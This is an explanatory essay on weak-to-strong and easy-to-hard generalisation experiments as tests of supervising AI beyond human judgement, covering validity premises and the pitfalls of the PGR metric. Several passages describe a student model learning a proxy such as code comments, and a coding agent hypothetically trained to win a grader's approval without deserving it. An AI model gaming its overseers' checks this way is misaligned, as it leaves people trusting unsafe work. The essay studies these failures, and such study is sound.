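# What Counts as Evidence of Weak-to-Strong and Easy-to-Hard Generalisation

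## The two experiments and the problem they stand in for

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model learns from a less capable model's answers and then outperforms it. Easy-to-hard generalisation occurs when a model trained only on easy examples with correct answers does well on hard ones. Researchers study both to learn whether people can train AI systems to do work that people cannot themselves judge. Nobody could mark the results of a direct test, so researchers run smaller experiments for which the right answers already exist.

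### Training on human judgement

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as answering questions or following instructions. The gains described below seem to depend on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests on hundreds of checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training), in which weak-to-strong generalisation appeared only once pretraining had gone far enough.

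Fine-tuning needs labels, which are the answers that go with the training examples. For many tasks nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers then train a model to predict those preferences, a step called reward modelling. This reward model scores the assistant's responses during further training, and the assistant learns to produce whatever scores well.

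All this works when the people doing the comparing can tell good work from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens when they can't. Their example is a program with a million lines of very complicated code, written by a system more capable than any human programmer. A reviewer has to decide whether the program does what the user wanted and whether it is safe to run. If the reviewer can't follow the code, they will approve some programs that look clean but contain a dangerous flaw, and reject some sound ones because they look odd. A reward model trained to fit these verdicts closely learns what the reviewer will approve, and the assistant then learns to produce that. Collecting more verdicts from the same reviewer doesn't help much, since they will keep missing the same kinds of flaw.

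In 2023 the million-line program was hypothetical. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a real software product of about that size, built at OpenAI over five months, in which the company's coding agent wrote every line. People may review changes to it but do not have to. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that agents at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, wrote over a million lines for a web browser in close to a week. A person reading one line per second, forty hours a week, would need about seven weeks to read a million lines once.

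Size is not the same as difficulty, of course. Engineers can run these programs, test them and read any part that worries them, and an expert could probably follow most individual pages. The 2023 example goes further and supposes code that experts cannot follow at all. Still, some of the strain is already visible. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the answer.)

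A *hard alignment case* is a judgement about an AI system's behaviour or work that people cannot make reliably and for which no correct labels exist. Whether the incomprehensible program is safe is one such case.

Poor labels might be enough even here, because a model that can write complicated code may well already represent internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of the many things the model can already tell apart matter to the supervisor. But the opposite outcome is just as easy to imagine, because training pushes a model to reproduce its labels, and a capable model might reproduce the mistakes too.

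### Weak-to-strong: a small model as the teacher

To find out which of these happens, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. One of their tasks uses SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each question with one candidate answer at a time, and the model has to say whether that answer is correct. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

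1. The researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, or teacher.
2. The teacher labels the second half, which it has not seen before. It gets some of the items wrong.
3. The researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This is the strong student. It gets no indication of which labels are mistaken.
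4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.
5. They score all three models on separate test items, using the correct labels, or ground truth.

If the student has only learned to copy its teacher, it will get the same score as the teacher. If it has learned the task despite the bad labels, it will score higher, perhaps close to the ceiling. The usual summary measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling that the student closes.

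The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. That range is a large part of the setup's appeal, because the researchers could pair almost any teacher with almost any student and see what happened as the gap between them grew, without recruiting human labellers.

Some versions of the experiment replace fine-tuning with a linear probe. The researchers leave the model unchanged, record its internal activations for each example, and fit a weighted sum of those activations to predict the label. A classifier this simple can't work out much on its own, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how plainly the model already represents the property. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels for both methods and got an average accuracy of 72% from probes and 82% from fine-tuning. A weighted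 sum of the activations could therefore recover much of the information the large model needed, but not all of it.

### Easy-to-hard: correct labels on part of the range

The other experiment uses correct labels, but only for easy questions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how hard they are for people, for instance by school grade. They trained a model on the easy questions and tested it only on hard ones. They compared its score with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the same model's score on the hard questions with no training for the task, and the upper one is its score after training on an equal number of hard questions with correct answers.

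In some runs, "training" meant fine-tuning or fitting a linear probe on 160 examples. In others, the researchers left the model unchanged and put eight or ten solved questions in the prompt. With Llama 2, an open model of 70 billion parameters, easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did. The share shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level science and mathematics questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the improvement, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

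The chess results were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles that human players find easy, and the models improved on the test set as a whole. But on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the same models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. So a capable model can't be relied on to generalise from easy to hard problems in every domain.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems graded in five levels of difficulty. They supplied problems with solutions for levels 1 to 3, but only the problems for levels 4 and 5. They trained one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to score them, reasoning that checking a solution is easier than finding one. They then generated many solutions to each hard problem and took a vote among the answers, weighted by the evaluator's scores. This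 beat a plain majority vote, although the evaluator had learned only from easy problems.

The two experiments differ in how the supervision is deficient. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the labels cover the whole range of difficulty, but an unknown portion of them are wrong, and the student may learn to copy the errors. In the easy-to-hard experiment, every label is right, but there are none above a certain difficulty, so the model may learn a rule that works on easy examples and fails on harder ones.

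Code reviewers could give verdicts on million-line programs, knowing they will often be mistaken, and hope the model learns what they meant by "safe". Or they could judge only fifty-line programs, get those right, and hope the model applies the same standard to the big ones. The second policy sounds more prudent, but it requires reviewers to know which programs they can judge correctly. In practice, supervision would probably be a mixture of the two, since people who label everything tend to do well on the easy examples and badly on the hard ones. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which design is closer to the problem that matters.

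### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues ran the weak-to-strong experiment on three kinds of task. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but their gains varied widely between kinds of task.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets of yes-or-no judgements on subjects including ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers report that a GPT-4 student typically closed roughly half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, however, they give a median nearer 25%. Larger students closed more of the gap, which is the trend one would want if the student is someday to be a superhuman system.

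In the chess experiment, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students closed almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could close more than 40% of it with teachers not much smaller than themselves. Unfortunately, larger students closed a smaller share of the gap than smaller students with the same teacher.

Students did worst on reward modelling, where they had to predict which of two responses human raters had preferred, using OpenAI's data from training ChatGPT. They usually closed about a tenth of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. Of the tasks tested, this is the nearest to how developers steer their models, and the researchers took the result as a sign that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

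Those results come from the simplest procedure, in which the student trains on whatever labels it gets. The researchers also tried several modifications, none of which worked across all three settings. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student then performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers. In chess, it helped to train in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. Neither change helped much with reward modelling, where additional training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, brought a modest improvement.

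Other groups have since found the same basic effect in other settings. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, from two different model families. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for a difference; on four more, the teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that increases the effect by learning when to trust the weak teacher and filtering its labels accordingly. On knowledge questions, mathematics problems and chess puzzles, students trained this way roughly matched, and sometimes beat, students trained with correct labels. The 2023 percentages are therefore out of date, at least for those kinds of task. Those tasks do not include predicting human preferences, where the original students did worst.

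### The missing answers

All of these numbers depend on known correct answers. The weak-to-strong experiment uses correct labels to train the teacher, to train the ceiling and to score the test. If a person replaces the teacher, the first use is no longer needed, but the other two are, and in a hard alignment case nobody can supply the labels for them. For example, if nobody understands a set of programs, nobody can train a ceiling on correct labels of their safety or count how many of the student's verdicts are right. The easy-to-hard experiment has slightly less of this problem because people can provide its training labels, but its test still needs hard questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues could use only questions that people had already labelled reliably, and they warn that their results may not carry over to settings where almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable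 labels, such as unsolved scientific questions.

The people who ran these experiments acknowledge this. EleutherAI points out that even when a model generalises as its supervisors hoped, somebody has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about how the method might fit into a larger plan, a co-author of the 2023 paper calls using it on tasks without ground truth a "leap of faith on generalization" and adds that he is not a fan of taking it. Evidence from tasks with known answers could reduce how much has to be taken on faith. How much it does so depends on what a good score on those tasks is evidence of, and on whether that still holds for tasks that can't be scored.

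## Four claims that one result can be taken to support

Suppose a student model answers 96% of test questions correctly and its teacher answered 87%. Readers could take this result to show that the student outperformed its teacher, that it learned what the teacher's answers were meant to convey, that the training method works, or that weak supervision would work on superhuman systems. The result is good evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the other three. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present test scores as measurements of a capability, when the scores are inferences that depend on some theory of what the capability is.

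The conclusions are easier to assess with exact definitions:

- The *gain claim*: on cases of the kind tested, the student gives the correct answer more often than its teacher does.
- The *concept claim*: the student answers according to the intended concept, the property that the supervisor meant to label. It would therefore still answer correctly where that concept and other properties that fit the labels come apart.
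- The *method claim*: the same training procedure would produce students that learn the intended concept on new tasks, and with new teachers and students.
- The *extrapolation claim*: the procedure would also do this in hard alignment cases, where nobody can check the answers.

An easy-to-hard experiment has no weak teacher, so the gain is measured relative to the same model without the easy training examples. The other definitions stay the same.

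Evidence can establish one of these claims without establishing the next. A student can outperform its teacher by relying on a property that only correlates with the right answer. It can learn the right concept in one experiment because the researchers happened to choose a concept it already represented clearly. And a procedure can succeed on every task with an answer key but fail on tasks without one, because people usually understand tasks with answer keys fairly well.

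People sometimes say that a method "works" when they mean only that it reliably produces gains. A method could produce gains on hundreds of tasks even if its students learned a different proxy on each one. That would be a respectable engineering result, but it would give little reason to trust the method on tasks where nobody can measure the gain.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured. A model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but its success on Olympiad problems is much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The paper calls accuracy on textbook exercises a criterion, because it can be measured directly, and mathematical reasoning a construct, because it can only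 be inferred. The gain claim is about a criterion, and the concept claim is about a construct.

### A thousand functions

Burns and colleagues list code security among the judgements that people might want to get from a superhuman model. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a student could appear to have learned to judge it.

A teacher labels 1,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) as secure or insecure. Half of them really are secure. Three rules fit the labels reasonably well: "is secure", "looks secure to the teacher" and "is well commented". Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what the program does. But careful programmers tend to write both secure code and good comments, so the rules usually agree. All three agree on 940 functions. Each rule disagrees with the other two on 20 of the remaining 60, so any two rules agree on 960 functions.

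On a random tenth of the 1,000 functions, the teacher also gives the opposite of the label its own standard calls for, so "looks secure to the teacher" matches 900 of its labels. "Is secure" agrees with the teacher's standard on 960 functions, and the teacher follows that standard on 864 of them. On the other 40, the standard gives the wrong label, but the teacher reverses it 4 times and so gives the right one. That makes 868 matches, so the teacher is right 86.8% of the time. By the same arithmetic, "is well commented" also matches 868 labels.

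Fitting the labels therefore slightly favours the teacher's standard, and it doesn't favour security over comments at all. The rule a student adopts will depend partly on which properties are salient to it, meaning that it represents them strongly.

The researchers test three students on another 1,000 functions from the same source, with the same mix of cases and correct labels. One student judges security and makes some mistakes, while the other two apply the wrong rule without error. The table gives the number of correct answers.

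| Test functions | Number | Student that judges security | Student that follows the teacher's standard | Student that follows comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All rules agree | 940 | 903 | 940 | 940 |
| Only "is secure" differs | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "looks secure to the teacher" differs | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| Only "is well commented" differs | 20 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 960 | 960 |

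All three students score 96%, about nine points above the teacher, so the gain claim is true of all of them, but the concept claim is true of only one. Testing them on 100,000 more functions from the same source would estimate the 96% more precisely, but the students would still score the same. The 940 functions on which the rules agree can't show which rule a student follows, because it gets the same credit there either way. On the other 60, the student that judges security gets 57 right and the others get 20 each.

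Those 60 functions are already in the ordinary test, but to use them a researcher has to suspect that comments might matter, sort the functions by how good their comments are, and know the correct answers. If good comments and security always went together in the data, there would be no such functions, and the researcher would have to write some.

Without an answer key, the researchers could only compare the students with the teacher's labels, and that comparison would rank the student that learned the intended task last. That student, which judges security, would match about 84% of the labels, compared with nearly 87% for the student that follows comments and 90% for the student that follows the teacher's standard.

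Every emerald examined so far is green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that this fits the rule "emeralds are green" no better than the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies his puzzle to tests of AI: many descriptions of what a model can do agree on every scored item but differ on the next kind of case. So no experiment can establish the concept claim against every possible rival, only rule out the rivals that somebody thought of and found cases to test.

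Real models can score similarly on familiar data and behave differently on unfamiliar data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several such models and concludes that scores on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose among them.

The rival rules in the example are realistic too. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six language models whether programs were correct, with and without an added comment that read "correct code". Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 84.8% of the faulty Java programs as faulty without the comment and 65.5% with it. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and they were judging correctness, not security. Still, a teacher with this weakness would produce labels that partly depend on comments.

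In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the invented experiment. They fine-tuned five models to detect security flaws. When the test mixed flawed functions with unrelated harmless ones, models trained without written reasoning scored well. But when each flawed function was paired with its repaired version, which differed only in the lines that matter to security, those models raised many false alarms on the repaired code. The pairs test whether a model can tell insecure code from code that only resembles it. The labels came from public collections of known flaws, not from a weak teacher, so a student can miss the intended concept even when no teacher's mistakes are involved. Training the models to reason in writing reduced the false alarms but made them miss more of the real flaws.

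The example assumes that a function can be judged vulnerable or safe on its own. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found that, for more than 90% of the functions in the popular labelled collections it studied, nobody could decide this without seeing the surrounding program. A function that crashes when it divides by zero, for instance, is harmless if the rest of the program never gives it a zero. Yet a simple classifier that used only word counts did about as well as the leading systems. A high score is therefore a reason for suspicion when the input doesn't contain the answer, and the invented functions have to come with enough context to show whether they are vulnerable.

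### From the score to the hard case

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes weak-to-strong experiments as a framework for verifying techniques meant to align superhuman systems. Using them that way requires an inference from "the student beat its teacher on this test" to "weak supervision will work in hard alignment cases". That inference needs at least six premises, and each objection in later sections challenges one or more of them.

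1. *Measurement.* The difference in scores reflects a real difference in accuracy on cases of this kind. Chance and faulty test labels threaten this premise, and misleading summaries such as a badly chosen PGR can exaggerate the difference. If the premise holds, the gain claim follows.
2. *Concept.* The student scored well because it answers according to the intended concept. Critics who suspect that it imitates its teacher, or that it relies on a salient feature that usually goes with the right answer, deny this premise. With it, the concept claim follows.
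3. *Cause.* Training on the weak labels produced the result. This is doubtful if a simple prompt would have done as well, or if pretraining had already shown the student human work at the level of the test.
4. *Repetition.* The procedure would do the same on tasks and models that played no part in its development. Researchers who try many methods and keep the one with the best test score put this premise at risk. Together with the concept and cause premises, it yields the method claim.
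5. *Likeness.* Hard alignment cases resemble the tested ones in whatever the method's success depended on. The resemblance could fail because cases that are hard for people differ from cases that are hard for a small model. It could also fail because the student gained by averaging out random errors, and human errors may be more systematic.
6. *Sufficiency.* The student's accuracy in the hard cases is high enough for the intended use. This might stop being true if developers used its verdicts as a training signal for another system, which could learn to win approval without deserving it.

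Burns and colleagues state many of their assumptions, most of which fall under likeness and sufficiency. They assume that future models will have a natural internal version of concepts such as honesty, and that this version will either withstand heavy optimisation or not need to. They also assume that the gap to bridge will be moderate, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective computing power. They don't think these assumptions necessarily hold by default, and they say that strong benchmark scores alone are not enough to justify the trust that high-stakes uses would require.

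An argument with six premises can fail even if each premise looks fairly safe. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.) The 80% is arbitrary, but the calculation shows why another experiment supporting the measurement premise, which is usually well supported already, adds little to the case for extrapolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare such an argument to a bridge with several spans, which may be impossible to cross if even one span fails.

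As Reynolds shows, two well-supported inferences don't automatically make a well-supported chain, because the conclusion of one study may not be what the next study started from. Suppose one study finds that students recover from a small model's mistakes on science questions, and another finds that human reviewers of long programs make mistakes just as often as that small model did. Together they don't establish that a student could recover from the reviewers' mistakes, because neither study shows that reviewers and small models make the same kinds of mistake. Burns and colleagues found that sets of labels with the same error rate produced very different students, depending on which items the errors fell on.

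### Internal, construct and external validity

Researchers who study people have long worried about the same gaps, which they divide into kinds of validity. The cause premise concerns internal validity, which is whether the thing the researchers changed caused the difference they measured. The concept premise concerns construct validity, which is whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure. The repetition and likeness premises concern external validity, which is whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating one kind as a substitute for another. For example, a sound measure of coding skill is not evidence that an AI assistant improved that skill.

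The gain claim requires less than any of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions for inferring from a test to further cases of the same kind: the test data are independent of the model, the researchers sample them independently from a single population, and there are enough of them.

Evidence of construct validity traditionally takes two forms, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Different measures of the same property should agree, and a measure should distinguish that property from others. A student that judges security should do well on a second test of security, such as predicting which functions an attacker can break, and deleting the code's comments shouldn't change its verdicts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks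 in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without those a gain may be hard to distinguish from chance.

The history of ImageNet, a famous image recognition test, is mildly encouraging for external validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how researchers rebuilt the test with new images collected in the same way as the originals. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on these, but their ranking stayed the same. If training methods behave similarly, "method A beats method B" may carry over to new tasks better than "method A closes 80% of the gap". However, all of the new images had known labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" to mean a move from one test with answers to others with answers, which is closer to the method claim than to the extrapolation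 claim.

Experiments on generalisation also differ in what changes between training and testing. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments on language models along five dimensions, one of which is whether the change is in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and labels, or in both. The standard weak-to-strong experiment changes the labels, and the easy-to-hard experiment changes the inputs. The mixed supervision that human reviewers would probably provide changes both, and good results from the two separate experiments don't show that a student would perform well when both change together.

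A further kind, criterion validity, would be the most convincing. A test has it when its results agree with a standard that everyone already accepts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews evidence about AI systems escaping human control, leaves criterion validity out because no accepted standard exists for the properties in question. Hard alignment cases also lack such a standard, by definition, so any evidence about them has to come from knowing what the student learned and why it should carry over.

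### Where a gain is all one needs

Someone who wants a useful model may reply that the concept claim isn't needed, because if the student makes fewer mistakes than its teacher, it doesn't matter how.

For many uses, it doesn't matter how the larger model gets better results. Suppose an online shop has a small model that sorts customers' messages into complaints and everything else, and trains a larger model on its labels. An employee marks 500 messages by hand and finds that the larger model makes fewer mistakes than the small one. Even if the larger model is mostly counting exclamation marks, the shop gets better sorting as long as customers keep writing in the same way. The employee can mark another 500 messages each month to see whether anything has changed. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from where the model is used replaces a broad claim about what it understands.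 Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues say that a test too narrow to measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim.

The example works because the shop can check the answers, its cases remain similar to the tested ones, nobody is trying to fool the model, and a mistake does little harm. The student that follows comments could be useful under the same conditions. A security team could use it to decide which functions to review first, as long as people eventually review them all.

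The student would make a bad gatekeeper. If programmers learned that commented code gets approved, or if a developer trained a coding agent to get the student's approval, every function would soon have excellent comments. The student would then approve all 1,000 functions, including the 500 insecure ones, and its accuracy would fall from 96% to 50% even though the student itself hadn't changed. The gain claim was true, but it covered only the old functions.

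Some uses fall in between, because the answers become known only later. Events show whether a forecast was right, and attackers eventually find some of the flaws that a reviewer missed. In these cases, people can test the gain claim afterwards, if they can tolerate the mistakes made in the meantime.

Burns and colleagues treat practical usefulness as a partial check on their research. One milestone they suggest is getting GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. They write that if their findings never helped with today's models, that would be a sign they were on the wrong track. But they also say that usefulness today is not enough to align superintelligent systems.

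The reply fails in a hard alignment case because, without correct labels, nobody can establish even the gain claim or run the monthly check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The paper warns that if training had taught the model the wrong property, the failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic.

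## Performance gap recovered: what the number measures and when it misleads

The gain claim needs only two scores, the student's and the teacher's. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also uses the strong ceiling's score, so that researchers can compare tasks where there was a lot to gain with tasks where there was little. A 12-point gain is modest if correct labels would have added 50 points, and impressive if they would have added 13. The formula is:

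PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 72%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that equals its teacher gets 0, and one that equals the ceiling gets 1. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher, and above 1 if the student beats the ceiling.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. If the teacher in the example scored 70% instead and the student reached 75%, PGR would fall to 0.5, even though the student would be 3 points more accurate than before. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for choosing which model to use.

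PGR also depends on the performance measure used to calculate it. EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Its percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those Burns and colleagues calculated from accuracy.

### Small gaps and extreme values

Dividing by the gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies any error in the scores, and a smaller gap magnifies it more. The table compares the example above with one in which the teacher scores 60%, the student 61.2% and the ceiling 62%. Both have a PGR of 0.6. Each row shows how the PGR changes if one score changes by a point.

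| Change | PGR with a 20-point gap | PGR with a 2-point gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Student one point higher | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Student one point lower | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Teacher one point higher | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Teacher one point lower | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Ceiling one point higher | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling one point lower | 0.63 | 1.20 |

An error of one point is quite ordinary. A test with 2,000 items measures an accuracy of 72% with a standard error of about one point, and training again with a different random seed (which sets, for instance, the order of the examples) can shift the score further. If the three scores have independent errors with the same standard error *s*, the standard error of PGR is roughly:

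(*s* / gap) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

With one-point errors and a PGR of 0.6, this gives an error in PGR of 0.06 for the 20-point gap and 0.62 for the 2-point gap. The approximation is poor for the 2-point gap, because the measured gap could easily be close to zero. The errors partly cancel when all three models are evaluated on the same test, as they usually are, but a reader can still learn very little from a PGR of 0.6 on a 2-point gap.

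Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels, mainly to see whether gains carry over to different preference data. Their in-distribution results include PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. They also published the accuracies, averaged over three seeds, so readers can see where these numbers came from.

| Models and data | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
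|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 89.20% | 88.05% | 1,537.5% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 67.63% | 71.31% | −1,315.4% |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 91.41% | 89.28% | 163.4% |

In the first row, the ceiling beat the teacher by 0.08 points, which is about one of the 1,222 test pairs. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.48 points for the teacher and 0.42 for the ceiling, too large to tell with any confidence which was better. If the ceiling had got two fewer pairs right, the same student's PGR would have been about −1,500%. The student in the third row gained more than four times as many points over its teacher as the student in the first row, but its PGR is about a ninth as large.

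The negative value is a little more informative. That student scored 3.42 points below its teacher, well outside the variation between seeds, so something went wrong in training. But the PGR is so large in magnitude almost entirely because the gap is only 0.26 points. Le and colleagues report PGR for comparison with earlier studies, and warn that it can take very large values when the gap is small.

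If the teacher outscores the ceiling, the gap is negative and PGR changes sign. With a teacher at 62% and a ceiling at 60%, a student at 58% is worse than both but has a PGR of 200%. A student at 63% is better than both, and its PGR is −50%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks PGR as invalid in such cases.

### The ceiling is only another trained model

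The ceiling can perform worse than the weak teacher because it is just a model trained on a particular set of labels with a particular procedure. The theoretical part of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives an extreme case. In its simplified setting, a large, randomly initialised model learns almost nothing even from correct labels, and so performs worse than a competent weak teacher.

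Burns and colleagues write that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows", but training on correct labels only estimates this. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines the ceiling more cautiously, as the most that the strong model can achieve with a given set of correct solutions. Even this definition assumes that the training procedure gets the most out of those solutions.

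The estimated ceiling can be too low if researchers train the strong model too briefly or on too few correct labels. Suppose the strong model would reach 75% with 500 correct labels, 80% with 5,000 and 84% with 50,000. For a student at 72% and a teacher at 60%, PGR would be 0.8, 0.6 or 0.5 respectively. A researcher who undertrains the ceiling model will therefore report a higher PGR for the same student.

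The ceiling may also leave out knowledge that only the teacher has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) averaged results over 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models. The students' accuracy was 75.1% before training. The teachers scored 4.1 points higher than this, the trained students 7.4 points higher and the usual ceilings 11.2 points higher. From these averages, PGR is 46%. The paper also estimates a ceiling that combines the teacher's knowledge with what the strong model can do after training on correct labels. That ceiling is 14.1 points above the students' starting accuracy, which lowers PGR to 33%.

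#### Matching the labels and the training

The comparison is fairer if the ceiling model is trained on as many correct labels as the student has weak ones, as in *Trust Functions*. The difference between the two then reflects the quality of the labels, not their number. The ceiling may still be lower than it could be. Weak labels are also easier to get than correct ones, so in practice a student might be trained on many more labels than any ceiling model could be.

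A comparison that uses equal numbers of examples can still be unfair if the researchers choose the student's examples more carefully. In the paper's chess experiment, a student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on weak labels that the method had selected as trustworthy. The same model trained on an equal number of correct labels solved 39.9%, so the student recovered 110% of what correct labels achieved. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the model solved 43.6%, and recovery measured against that score is 101%. Most of the student's 4.2-point advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The selection is a real achievement, but the 110% isn't evidence that weak labels are generally better than correct ones.

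An extra training step raises a similar problem. Burns and colleagues found that additional training on conversation text helped their students with reward modelling, but it also helped models that were then trained on correct preferences. They therefore used a ceiling model that had gone through the same additional training.

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling 80%, which makes PGR 0.1. The extra step raises the student to 66% and the ceiling to 84%. PGR is then 0.25 with the new ceiling, but would be 0.3 with the old one. The 0.3 figure combines the student's better use of weak labels with the underlying model's improvement at the task. In the actual experiment, PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points after the researchers adjusted the ceiling. They had not given the teacher the extra step in that comparison, but PGR also improved in a further experiment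 where they did.

Some studies define the ceiling differently. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) fine-tunes the student on a weak model's written reasoning, but trains the ceiling model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. Its "reasoning gap recovered" uses the same formula as PGR. This is a sensible way to test whether weak supervision can replace training that takes more compute. However, a student that recovers 90% of this gap may not have recovered 90% of the gap to a model fine-tuned on correct solutions.

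#### Where the gap starts

Changing the lower end of the gap can matter even more than changing the upper end. *Trust Functions* measures "recovery" from the student's score before training instead of from the teacher's score. In its tests of general knowledge, a teacher with 43.1% accuracy labelled data for a 13-billion-parameter student that already scored 73.8%. The student scored 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Recovery is 12.2%, since the student gained 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points. PGR for the same results would be 83%, or 31.6 of 38.1 points, because it is measured from the teacher's 43.1%.

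Both calculations are correct, but the second counts everything the student could already do as a gain from weak-label training. A reader who sees only "83% of the gap recovered" would probably think the training had achieved a lot.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses a different lower reference point. Experimenters usually need some correct labels to train the teacher, and they could use these to train the strong model directly. The paper compares the error of this directly trained model with that of the weak-to-strong student. If the directly trained model does better, there was no practical reason to use a teacher, however high the PGR.

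### Stopping training with the answers in hand

Performance gap recovered depends partly on when training stops, because a student's accuracy often rises at first and then falls as it begins to fit its teacher's errors. In the 2023 reward-modelling experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, the decline could begin well before the end of the first pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in an analysis of small image-style networks with plentiful data. The student corrects its teacher's labels early on, but too much training can make it worse again.

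A researcher with the correct labels can test the student at intervals during training and keep the version that scores best. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, but did it to measure how much accuracy the students lost by training for too long. It raised PGR over the final version by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points on reward modelling.

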